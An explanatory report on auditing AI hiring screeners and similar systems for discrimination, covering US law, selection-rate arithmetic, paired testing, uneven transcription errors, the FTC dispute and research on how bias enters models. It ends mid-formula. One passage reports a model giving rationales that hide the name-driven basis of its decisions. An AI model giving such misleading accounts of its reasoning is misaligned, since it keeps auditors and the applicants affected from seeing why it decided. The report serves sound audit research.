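# Auditing deployed AI systems for discriminatory outputs, as distinct from factual errors

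## What a bias audit examines

A bias audit checks whether a system used in decisions about people treats some of them worse because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait. Employers, lenders, hospitals and customer-service departments now use AI systems to help make these decisions. Hiring is a good place to begin because the law is well developed and the tools are already common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 90% for the share of US employers that use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

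### A résumé screener

Suppose a company receives two thousand applications for one job. Its recruiters have set up a screening assistant built on a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. For each applicant, the software gives the model a job description, the résumé and a set of instructions, and the model returns a short summary and a score from 1 to 5. A recruiter skims the summaries of everyone who scores at or above a cut-off, opens some of their résumés and decides whom to interview.

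In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a similar pipeline and ran 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through it. They added transcripts of recorded interviews to the input and asked for separate scores on experience, professionalism and fit, alongside an overall recommendation from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". As far as they knew, the district itself used no algorithm.

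The assistant's score and summary affect applicants at different stages. The score can determine whether a person looks at the application at all. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored applicants on how they played online games, and found that the average position drew 2,404 applications. No hiring team reads that many, so the researchers count "do not recommend" as a rejection. The summary matters for the applicants who get through, since a busy recruiter may read little else. Summaries can be accurate and still leave out one group's achievements more often than another's, which a check for false statements would miss. If the company lets the assistant send rejections itself, the assistant becomes an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, and no recruiter checks the score before the rejection goes out.

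An audit examines the deployed system, which includes the model and the prompts, data, tools and human steps through which an organisation uses it. The cut-off for passing can change the result by itself. Gaebler and colleagues scored applicants for teaching jobs with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups were nearly level. The estimates were imprecise, so none of the three results deserves much weight by itself, but all three came from the same model and the same scores. Employers also differ in how they divide scores. Some pymetrics clients used a plain yes or no, while others split the same scores into red, yellow and green, or into five tiers.

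Changing the model can also change an audit's result. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models with the same instruction and fictitious candidates. The oldest model favoured white-sounding names, while the newer ones showed either no clear gap or a gap in the other direction. A vendor's assurance that its model passed a bias test is therefore weak evidence about bias at a company with its own prompt, applicants and recruiters.

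### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids using as a basis for unequal treatment. For US employers, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that it also covers sexual orientation and gender identity. Separate statutes protect workers aged 40 or over and people with disabilities.

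Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes a 2019 case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, brought against a retail chain after employees at two stores allegedly told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. An employer's reasons make little difference. A manager who dislikes a group and one who merely assumes that its members are less productive on average both treat individuals according to their group. An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a résumé screener. If the score drops when only the name changes, the applicant has received different treatment, whatever pattern in the model's training produced the drop.

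Disparate impact, also known as adverse impact, means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. In another 2019 case, the EEOC sued a trucking company, alleging that its physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women. Every applicant took the same test, so the dispute in such a case is about the test's effect and whether the job requires what it measures. A screener that marks down any employment gap would raise the same questions if women have more gaps and the gaps do little to predict how well someone will work.

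In European law, direct discrimination roughly corresponds to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination to disparate impact. Under the test for indirect discrimination, a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

In the United States, disparate impact is currently the more contested of the two ideas. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional.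 In its announcement, the Justice Department argued that the EEOC's guidelines had pushed employers to discriminate by race because they could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

The DOJ opinion applies more narrowly than its language suggests. It binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not change the text of Title VII, and private plaintiffs and states can still bring disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer that stopped measuring its outcomes because of the opinion would be taking a real legal risk.

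### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

To measure disparate impact, auditors usually start with the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. Suppose the résumé screener recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for interview, giving selection rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for Black applicants it is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

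Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which appear in the EEOC's section of the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024). They are also among the guidelines that the Office of Legal Counsel rejected. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old" hiring guidelines, probably these, for review. The same calculation is now used well beyond these guidelines. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate the ratio by race and gender and to publish it, but it requires nothing further if the ratio is low.

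A ratio of 0.6 calls for further inquiry. Under the Guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure that has adverse impact by validating it, which means showing evidence that it predicts job performance or measures something the job needs. The employer should also look for an alternative that works about as well and excludes fewer people. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of candidates. Auditors pair the ratio with a significance test because small numbers often make it unreliable. If 3 of 10 candidates are selected from one group and 5 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, but one more selection from the first group would raise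 it to 0.8.

The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability, so an audit that follows them will not cover older or disabled applicants unless someone adds those categories. Under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies would ordinarily examine individual hiring steps only if the process as a whole showed adverse impact. An organisation auditing an AI screener has good reason to calculate adverse impact for both the screener and the whole process, because recruiters may be unknowingly compensating for a skewed screener, and that compensation will end if the company automates their step.

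### Decisions and portrayals

This arithmetic applies only when a system gives or withholds something, such as an interview or a loan. Researchers often call the harm from being refused an allocational harm. An AI system can also harm people through how it portrays them, which researchers call a representational harm. For example, a customer-service assistant might answer a question about a religious holiday with a demeaning stereotype, or take a more condescending tone with customers whose English is not fluent, even though the customer may still get the refund. Representational harm has no selection rate, so an auditor has to judge the text itself or ask the people who received it.

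The two can also occur together. If the screener's summaries describe men as leading projects and women as helping with them, the portrayal is objectionable in itself and may also bias the recruiter's choice.

### The paired test

If the company's records show an impact ratio of 0.6, the assistant may be marking Black applicants down because of race, or these particular applicants may have had less relevant experience. Records often cannot show which explanation is correct, because people who look alike in the data may have differed in ways that only the employer could see. Economists faced the same problem in studying human employers, long before language models were used to screen résumés.

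One early way to test for hiring discrimination was to send matched pairs of actors, one Black and one white, to apply for the same job. Critics objected that training cannot make two people identical. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and might behave accordingly, and the method was so expensive that samples were small and a few badly matched pairs could drive the result. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious résumés instead. They sent 4,870 in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly assigned each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people misidentified.

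Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names, a difference of about 50%. A white name was estimated to increase callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience would. A stronger résumé helped white applicants noticeably and Black applicants hardly at all. The pattern was visible only in the combined results, not in a single employer's responses. About 88% of the advertisements produced equal treatment, mostly because the employer called nobody, while 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black applicants.

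Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged weaknesses in their study. It measured callbacks, not job offers. Some employers may not notice a name or connect it with a race, and many Black applicants do not have a distinctively Black name. The study also covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, and people find work in other ways. Most of these cautions apply with little change to tests of AI systems.

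Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale between 2019 and 2021. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, up to eight per vacancy, and recorded whether the employer made contact within 30 days. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points equals 9% of the Black contact rate. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For gender, the average gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed both groups, and anyone who judges one deployed system by how AI models behave in general can miss discrimination in the same way.

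A system can pass the four-fifths rule and still treat people differently because of race. The callback rates from the 2004 experiment give an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the rule's threshold. The contact rates from the 2022 experiment give a ratio of 0.92, which would normally cause no concern, but the random assignment of names leaves little doubt that race lowered the chance of a reply.

Groups may fare unequally even when software removes names before scoring, so that changing a name cannot affect the result. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the teachers' applications they studied, and the impact ratios barely changed.

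A paired test of an AI system is an experiment that submits cases identical except for a signal of a protected characteristic and compares the outputs. It can be stricter than a paired test of people. An employer might notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so the economists sent different résumés and relied on randomisation to even out the differences. An AI screener can receive the same file repeatedly with only the signal of race or sex changed. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders.

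Besides such controlled experiments, auditors can use records of decisions about real people, and conversation logs together with users' own judgments of how a system treated them. Published audits, official inspections and lawsuits add evidence about systems that outsiders could not otherwise examine.

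## How a discriminatory output differs from a factual error

A factual error is an output that states something false about the world or about the documents the system was given. When the system has made the statement up, people often call it a hallucination. A discriminatory output involves disparate treatment or contributes to a disparate impact. The résumé screener can produce outputs that are factually wrong, discriminatory, both or neither.

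### Four outputs from one screener

Suppose the vacancy is for an electrician, the job requires a state licence, and the company passes applicants who score 4 or 5.

One applicant has eight years' experience and a licence. The AI system's summary mentions both, and it gives the résumé a score of 4. The score stays the same when an auditor resubmits the résumé under other names. This output is correct and, as far as the test shows, fair.

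Another applicant's summary mentions a dismissal that appears nowhere in the résumé. Fabrications like this appear in about two of every hundred summaries the assistant writes, at the same rate for every group the auditor checks. The applicant has good reason to be angry, but this is a factual error, not discrimination.

In a different file, every sentence of the assistant's summary is true, but the applicant scores 4 under a name common among white Americans and 3 under a name common among Black Americans. A model can return different scores for an unchanged file, so the auditor runs both versions many times. If the gap persists, the assistant is treating applicants differently because of race, and nobody could have discovered this by comparing the summary with the résumé.

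The last summary leaves out the applicant's licence. Every sentence in it is true, but a recruiter who reads only the summary will assume that she cannot legally do the job. The assistant omits the licence for 3% of women and 1% of men. Each omission is a mistake, but the higher rate for women is also a discriminatory pattern, since it is hard to think of a justification for omitting their licences more often.

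| Output | Compared with the résumé | Compared with other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary, same score under any name | No problem | No problem |
| Invented dismissal, equally likely for anyone | False statement | No problem |
| Accurate summary, lower score under a Black name | No problem | Different treatment by race |
| Missing licence, more often for women | Problem only if the checker looks for omissions | Unequal error rates by sex |

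### What each check compares

An error check compares one output with the facts or with a source. For example, someone reads a summary of a résumé and checks whether the résumé supports each sentence. A more thorough checker also lists the job's requirements and checks whether the summary mentions them, which would catch the missing licence. Neither check requires knowing the applicant's race or sex.

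A discrimination check compares outputs with each other. A paired test does this with two versions of one case. If s(x, a) is the score that an assistant gives to qualifications x under a name that suggests group a, the auditor compares s(x, a) with s(x, b) and doesn't have to decide what the right score for x is. This is an advantage in hiring, where people disagree about what a good application deserves. It is also a limitation, because an assistant that gave every applicant a 3 would pass the test despite being useless.

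The other kind of discrimination check compares groups of real people, so the auditor needs to know or estimate which group each person belongs to. An overall accuracy figure cannot replace it. With two groups, A and B, the arithmetic is:

overall error rate = (A's share of applicants × A's error rate) + (B's share × B's error rate)

If half the applicants are women, an assistant that drops 3% of women's licences and 1% of men's has the same 2% overall error rate as one that drops 2% of everyone's. A vendor could truthfully report 98% accuracy for either. Errors that affect a small group are even harder to see in the average. If a group makes up 2% of applicants and the assistant garbles a fifth of the group's files, that adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate.

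In its 2024 risk profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation", its word for confidently stated false content, separately from "harmful bias or homogenization". The bias entry includes differences in how well a system performs for different subgroups, so the missing licences would come under both headings.

### When errors fall unevenly

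Speech transcription is a real example. Employers can give a screener transcripts of recorded interviews, as Gaebler and colleagues did in their experiment with teaching applications. If the transcription software makes more mistakes with some speakers, the screener evaluates those applicants using less accurate transcripts.

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises the results. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful in themselves, for example because they added violence or a false association. Invented passages were more common for speakers who paused longer,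 and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) also describes such inventions as disproportionately affecting people with speech impairments.

Transcription errors can be discriminatory if they disproportionately affect disabled speakers, because disability is a protected characteristic. This can happen even at an error rate of 1%, which would look respectable in most accuracy reports. An invented violent remark in an interview transcript could end an application.

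The link with pauses also suggests a cause, because Whisper tends to write text when there is nothing to transcribe. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Much of the text was fillers, applause markers and phrases typical of subtitles. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced the rate for the same version from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. The two starting rates, 40.3% and 86.88%, are so far apart that an employer can learn little from either about its own recordings.

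*CrisperWhisper* (2024) later tested a modified version of Whisper on the AphasiaBank files that Koenecke and colleagues had analysed. It found no harmful inventions, though the model got stuck producing repeated text on 10 recordings, a fault that could be removed by deleting implausibly short words. Koenecke and colleagues' results therefore cannot be used to estimate the error rate of every current transcription product. The tests on recordings without speech cannot show whether people with aphasia still get worse transcripts than other people, because those recordings have no speakers to compare. An employer that transcribes interviews would have to measure that difference itself.

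### Why the risks differ

A reader can often spot a factual error in a single output. If an AI summary of a résumé wrongly says that the applicant was dismissed from a job, the recruiter can find the error by opening the résumé, and the applicant would notice it if the company showed her the summary. Discrimination that lowers her score from 4 to 3 is harder to notice, because she knows only her own result and the recruiter sees a sensible summary with a plausible score. Someone has to compare outputs across applicants to detect it, and usually no one is assigned to do that.

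An auditor also needs enough outputs to compare the groups. In the licence example, where the error rates are 3% and 1%, an auditor needs about 765 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A manager who reads fifty summaries before launch will probably see at most one missing licence, and could not tell from that whether women's licences are omitted more often.

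The undetected pattern does more harm at scale. Suppose a Black name pushes 3% of Black applicants below the cut-off. Among 1,000 Black applicants for one vacancy, 30 miss the chance of an interview, and the same happens at the next vacancy. Random errors also accumulate, but they affect a similar share of every group. Human recruiters have prejudices too, but these differ from person to person and may partly offset one another, whereas a single assistant applies the same bias to every file it scores.

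Discriminatory outputs and factual errors create different kinds of legal liability. Some US laws penalise false information about people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites two cases that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought against tenant-screening companies under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. One company, RealPage, had sometimes wrongly linked prospective tenants to criminal records. The complaint in such a case rests on the falsehood. An applicant who brings a discrimination claim under Title VII does not have to prove that anything was false, and the employer may be liable even if every summary was accurate.

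The two problems also need different remedies. If the system invents a dismissal in an applicant's work history, the company can correct it, score the file again and apologise. If the error has an identifiable source, such as a badly scanned document, the company can fix that too. Correcting one applicant's score does not remove a racial penalty that affects thousands. To do that, the company has to change the prompt, the model, the cut-off or the way recruiters use the scores, then test again. It also has to decide what to do about past rejections, though often it can only estimate how many people would have passed under a fair system and cannot identify them.

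### Truth is not always a defence

An employer might reply that its screener just reflects the facts. The US Supreme Court considered a version of that argument in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department's pension plan paid retired men and women the same monthly amount for the same service and salary. Because women live longer on average and would collect for longer, the department required them to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men.

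Both sides accepted the statistics. The Court still held that women's higher contributions violated Title VII, because the statute protects individuals and the mortality tables described women only as a class. Many women die younger than the average man, and the department could not use the tables to identify which of its employees would. Every woman took home less pay because of her sex, whether or not the generalisation was true of her. The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that in insurance, better risks always subsidise poorer ones.

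If men leave the electrician's job sooner than women on average, slightly lowering every man's score might make the screener better at predicting who stays. An audit of predictive accuracy would then favour the adjusted screener, but under *Manhart* the adjustment would still be disparate treatment.

An employer can defend a neutral rule against a disparate-impact claim with evidence that the requirement predicts job performance, but that evidence cannot justify a rule that uses sex itself. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs in which sex, religion or national origin is a genuine occupational qualification, but none for race.

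### When identical treatment is wrong

A fair system sometimes gives different people different answers. Suppose a customer asks an assistant whether they must register for the US military draft. The correct answer depends on the customer's sex, because the law requires only men to register. A paired test that changed only the customer's sex would produce two different answers, which a careless auditor would wrongly record as a failure.

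Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, define "difference awareness" as the ability to distinguish between groups when the distinction matters, and test it with 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some questions concern facts, such as who is subject to the military draft. Others call for a value judgement, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist does more harm than calling a girl one. They separate both kinds from tests of association, which measure whether a model links a group with some trait. Each kind needs its own interpretation. A wrong answer about the draft is a factual error, but people can reasonably disagree about degrees of harm, so a company that changes its model's answers to questions about harm is making a value judgement.

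Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may worsen it. One possible reason is that these methods teach a model to ignore group membership altogether, even when the law or the facts make it relevant. An organisation that reports only how rarely its assistant distinguishes between groups could be rewarding that mistake.

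Disability law creates the same difficulty in hiring. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, so giving a blind applicant the same on-screen test as everyone else can be unlawful. For the résumé screener, changing a name should almost never change the score. Adding a request for extra time or an accessible format should change how the company handles the application but should not lower the score. The auditor has to decide which differences are legitimate before looking at the results, because otherwise any difference will be easy to explain away.

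### The Federal Trade Commission's objection

In *Manhart*, an employer used an accurate generalisation when the law forbade it. The FTC has recently raised the reverse concern, that companies will distort accurate outputs to avoid unequal results. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the agency to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order gave the FTC 90 days, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC responded in July, more than three months late, with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

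The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A law firm's analysis, Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), quotes the central passages. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems are designed to achieve users' objectives faithfully and accurately, within technical and resource limits.
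2. Reasonable consumers therefore expect the systems to aim for accurate outputs.
3. A company that steers its system towards another objective without saying so may mislead those consumers about something that matters to them, which is deception under Section 5.
4. Laws that make companies liable for disparate impact, such as Colorado's, give them a reason to do this by altering accurate outputs.
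5. Complying with state law is no defence, because a company's motives for deceiving consumers are irrelevant.
6. Federal law therefore overrides a state law to the extent that the state law requires such deception.

In the proposal, the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering. One of its examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions so as to correct "historical injustices". A wrong answer caused by a model's technical limitations is not in itself deception under Section 5, although a company might violate Section 5 by misrepresenting how often such errors happen. A company can avoid liability through disclosure, but it must be prominent enough to change what people expect, and a line deep in the terms of service may not be enough.

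The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre broadly sympathetic to uniform federal AI policy, disputes the claim about what companies have promised. It quotes warnings from six providers, including OpenAI's statement that "accuracy will never reach 100%". These warnings only partly answer the argument, because the FTC's complaint is about what the system is meant to do, and a company can admit that its model makes mistakes while still leading customers to believe that the model is meant to be accurate. ICLE makes a stronger point when it adds that none of the policies promises complete ideological neutrality. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agrees with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements.

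The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an advocacy and research group, argues that a reasonable person who applies for a job or a loan expects the company to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. An output adjusted to comply with those laws would then be what the consumer expected. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate, but support for a rule is weak evidence of what people assume about products already on sale. The ACLU says the FTC has offered no evidence that reasonable consumers expect AI outputs to ignore discrimination law, a related argument that does not depend on polls.

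The main disagreement is over whether reducing discrimination makes outputs less accurate. The ACLU calls this trade-off a false dichotomy, citing a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that favoured men because they hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that would bring the recommendations closer to what an employer wanted to know. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* similarly argues that the FTC's position contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems.

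For the résumé screener, the answer depends on which output the company changes. Removing a penalty for Black names makes no statement false, and restoring women's missing licences makes the summaries more accurate. The FTC's concern is stronger when a neutral criterion predicts performance but also excludes more members of one group, because weakening that criterion could make the scores less accurate. Even then, the employer could defend the criterion as job-related, so the law does not simply require equal results. *Manhart* shows that federal law itself sometimes forbids the more accurate prediction, so it is hard to treat every such loss of accuracy as an ideological distortion by a state.

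The ACLU also objects to treating these outputs as truthful speech. It accepts that the First Amendment protects many of the choices developers make about what a chatbot should say, and ICLE argues for the same protection. But the ACLU regards using AI to decide who gets a job or a home as conduct. A screening score fits that description well, because its main effect is to determine whether an applicant gets any further.

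The three organisations largely reject the last step of the FTC's argument, that federal law overrides state law. ICLE shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state rules, but it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both the state's requirements and Section 5. It notes that the FTC relied on a Supreme Court case about natural gas regulation, an area that Congress had taken over completely, whereas state consumer-protection laws have long operated alongside the FTC Act. EPIC argues that only Congress can displace the state laws, and that Congress has rejected attempts to do so. The ACLU adds that courts decide such conflicts by examining a specific state law, so a general policy statement cannot settle them.

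EPIC goes further, arguing that discrimination is itself an unfair practice under Section 5 when it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that no larger benefit outweighs. A biased screening system can cause such an injury, and applicants can't reasonably avoid it because they rarely choose the software that assesses them. The FTC took a similar approach in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers in particular. The agency is unlikely to extend that approach to disparate impact soon. In August 2026 it announced that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*.

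The FTC's AI policy statement was still listed as a proposal in the Federal Register at the end of August 2026, after the comment period closed on 31 July. Even a final version would explain how the agency intends to apply Section 5, without creating a new legal duty. An employer that adjusts its screener to reduce discrimination can lower its risk by telling the people who rely on the scores what it changed and why. Arnold & Porter cautions that it is unclear whether a general statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would satisfy the FTC.

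## How bias enters a deployed system

Suppose the résumé screener scores an electrician's application. Her score depends on a model that a developer trained in two stages, a prompt that the company wrote, and perhaps documents that the software looked up or notes it kept from earlier sessions. It also depends on details in the application that may reveal her race or sex without stating it. Unequal treatment can enter at any of these points, and a company that wants to remove it needs to know where it entered. The most useful experiments change one factor and hold the others constant.

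### Training text

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of writing, much of it from the web. The web is full of stereotypes, so this training text is the obvious place to look for the source of bias. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice on different text, but that is expensive. Testing a base model, which has had only this first stage of training, is much cheaper.

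In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested nine base models and 20 instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models had gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and human preferences. They used US labour statistics to generate candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. Each résumé came in eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not disabled. A short block of text stated these traits, so the models did not have to guess them from a name. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

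The candidates in a pair could differ in qualifications as well as traits, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects. In simplified form:

log(P(choose i) / P(choose j)) = β₁ × Δfemale + β₂ × ΔBlack + β₃ × Δdisabled + differences in qualifications + order of presentation

Δfemale is 1 if only candidate i is a woman, −1 if only candidate j is, and 0 otherwise. A β₁ of 0.12 means a model chooses a woman about 13% more often than an otherwise identical man.

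The base models chose women 2.6% more often, Black candidates 1.9% more often and disabled candidates 3.4% less often. They also barely responded to qualifications, and the regression explained almost none of their choices. A model that picks nearly at random cannot show much bias, whatever stereotypes it has learned, so these small effects are not evidence that training text does little harm.

### Post-training

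On average, the instruction-tuned models chose female candidates 13% more often, Black candidates 8% more often and disabled candidates 6% less often. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. Some favoured disabled candidates and others disfavoured them.

Wang, Shen and Thaler compared their results with a meta-analysis of 169 experiments on human employers, who gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer and women 4% more. The models instead favored Black applicants, penalized disabled applicants much less and favored women more strongly. Title VII protects men and white applicants too, so an auditor who looks only for penalties against historically disadvantaged groups could miss disparate treatment.

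To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared ten instruction-tuned models with their own base versions. The weights in their regression convert to these differences in how often the models chose each group:

| Group | Before post-training | After post-training | Reported growth of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +2.6% | +13.5% | 396% |
| Black candidates, compared with white | +1.9% | +10.1% | 413% |
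| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | 152% |

The figures after post-training differ slightly from the averages for all 20 models because the matched pairs leave out the commercial models, whose base versions are not public.

Post-training also made the models much more responsive to qualifications, raising the weight on each by between 235% and 352%. Measured against the weight of one year of education, being a woman was equivalent to 1.2 extra years before post-training and 1.3 after. Being Black went from 0.9 years to 1.0, and the disability penalty shrank from 1.6 years to 0.9. Much of the amplification that the paper's title refers to therefore seems to come from models responding more strongly to everything in the file. A disabled applicant is still worse off in absolute terms, because her disability hardly affected the near-random choice made before post-training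 but now noticeably lowers her chances.

The effects also depended on the rest of the résumé. Post-training increased the reward for general skills for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates, though disabled candidates with average qualifications gained the least overall. When a résumé showed no work experience, post-training added a penalty for all three groups. An audit that uses only strong, detailed résumés could miss that penalty.

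To find out why disability might fare worst, Wang, Shen and Thaler looked at Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. They used an AI judge to classify the 110,295 examples in the safety part of one of Olmo-3's post-training datasets, and checked samples of the judge's labels against human labels. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples containing arguments for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

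They also changed one label at a time on the first of two candidates whose résumés described both as white, male and non-disabled. At each layer, or step of processing, they measured how far the change moved the model's internal state towards choosing the first candidate, then subtracted the base model's result. At the final layer of the larger Olmo-3 model, post-training had shifted the effect of the Black label by +0.440 and the female label by +0.267, but the disabled label by −0.083. Averaged across layers, disability also had the least favourable shift in two other models.

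The models in each matched pair share an architecture and a starting point, so comparing them supports a causal claim about post-training as a whole, but it does not show which part of post-training was responsible. The shortage of disability examples is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is a correlation in one model family. Testing it would require adding such examples, repeating the post-training and checking whether the penalty shrinks. The internal measurements do not show the cause either, because they track movement towards the model's answer and so largely describe the same behaviour in another form.

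### The operator's prompt

An employer that buys access to a model cannot redo its post-training, but it can write the prompt. The easiest remedy for bias is to add a sentence telling the model to ignore race and sex. Earlier experiments suggested that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it worked mainly in simple prompts.

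For "Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability" (2025), researchers changed the names and pronouns on real IT résumés to signal race and gender, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles. With little else in the prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture copied from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. With the added details, three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Newer models have since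 replaced all of these, so the sizes of the gaps are less useful now than the finding that realistic details can produce them.

The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. One possible explanation was the diversity language on Meta's careers page, which the researchers had used for details about the company. When they deleted those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

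Small changes to the prompt had effects that an employer would struggle to predict. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap, but adding that the company would accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer that tests a short prompt and then deploys a longer one therefore hasn't tested the system it is using.

Reading the model's explanations would not have exposed the problem. Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasoning for mentions of race or gender and found none, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns. In one example, the same résumé appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. In both cases, the model commented on the military background and the unpolished format. It recommended an interview for Williams "despite some format issues"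 but listed the outdated format among its reasons for rejecting Baker.

### Editing the model's internal representations

As an alternative to instructions, Karvonen and Marks altered the model's internal processing. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts that signalled Black people and over texts that signalled white people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave a direction that roughly corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. Whenever the model processed a file, they moved its position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

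v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

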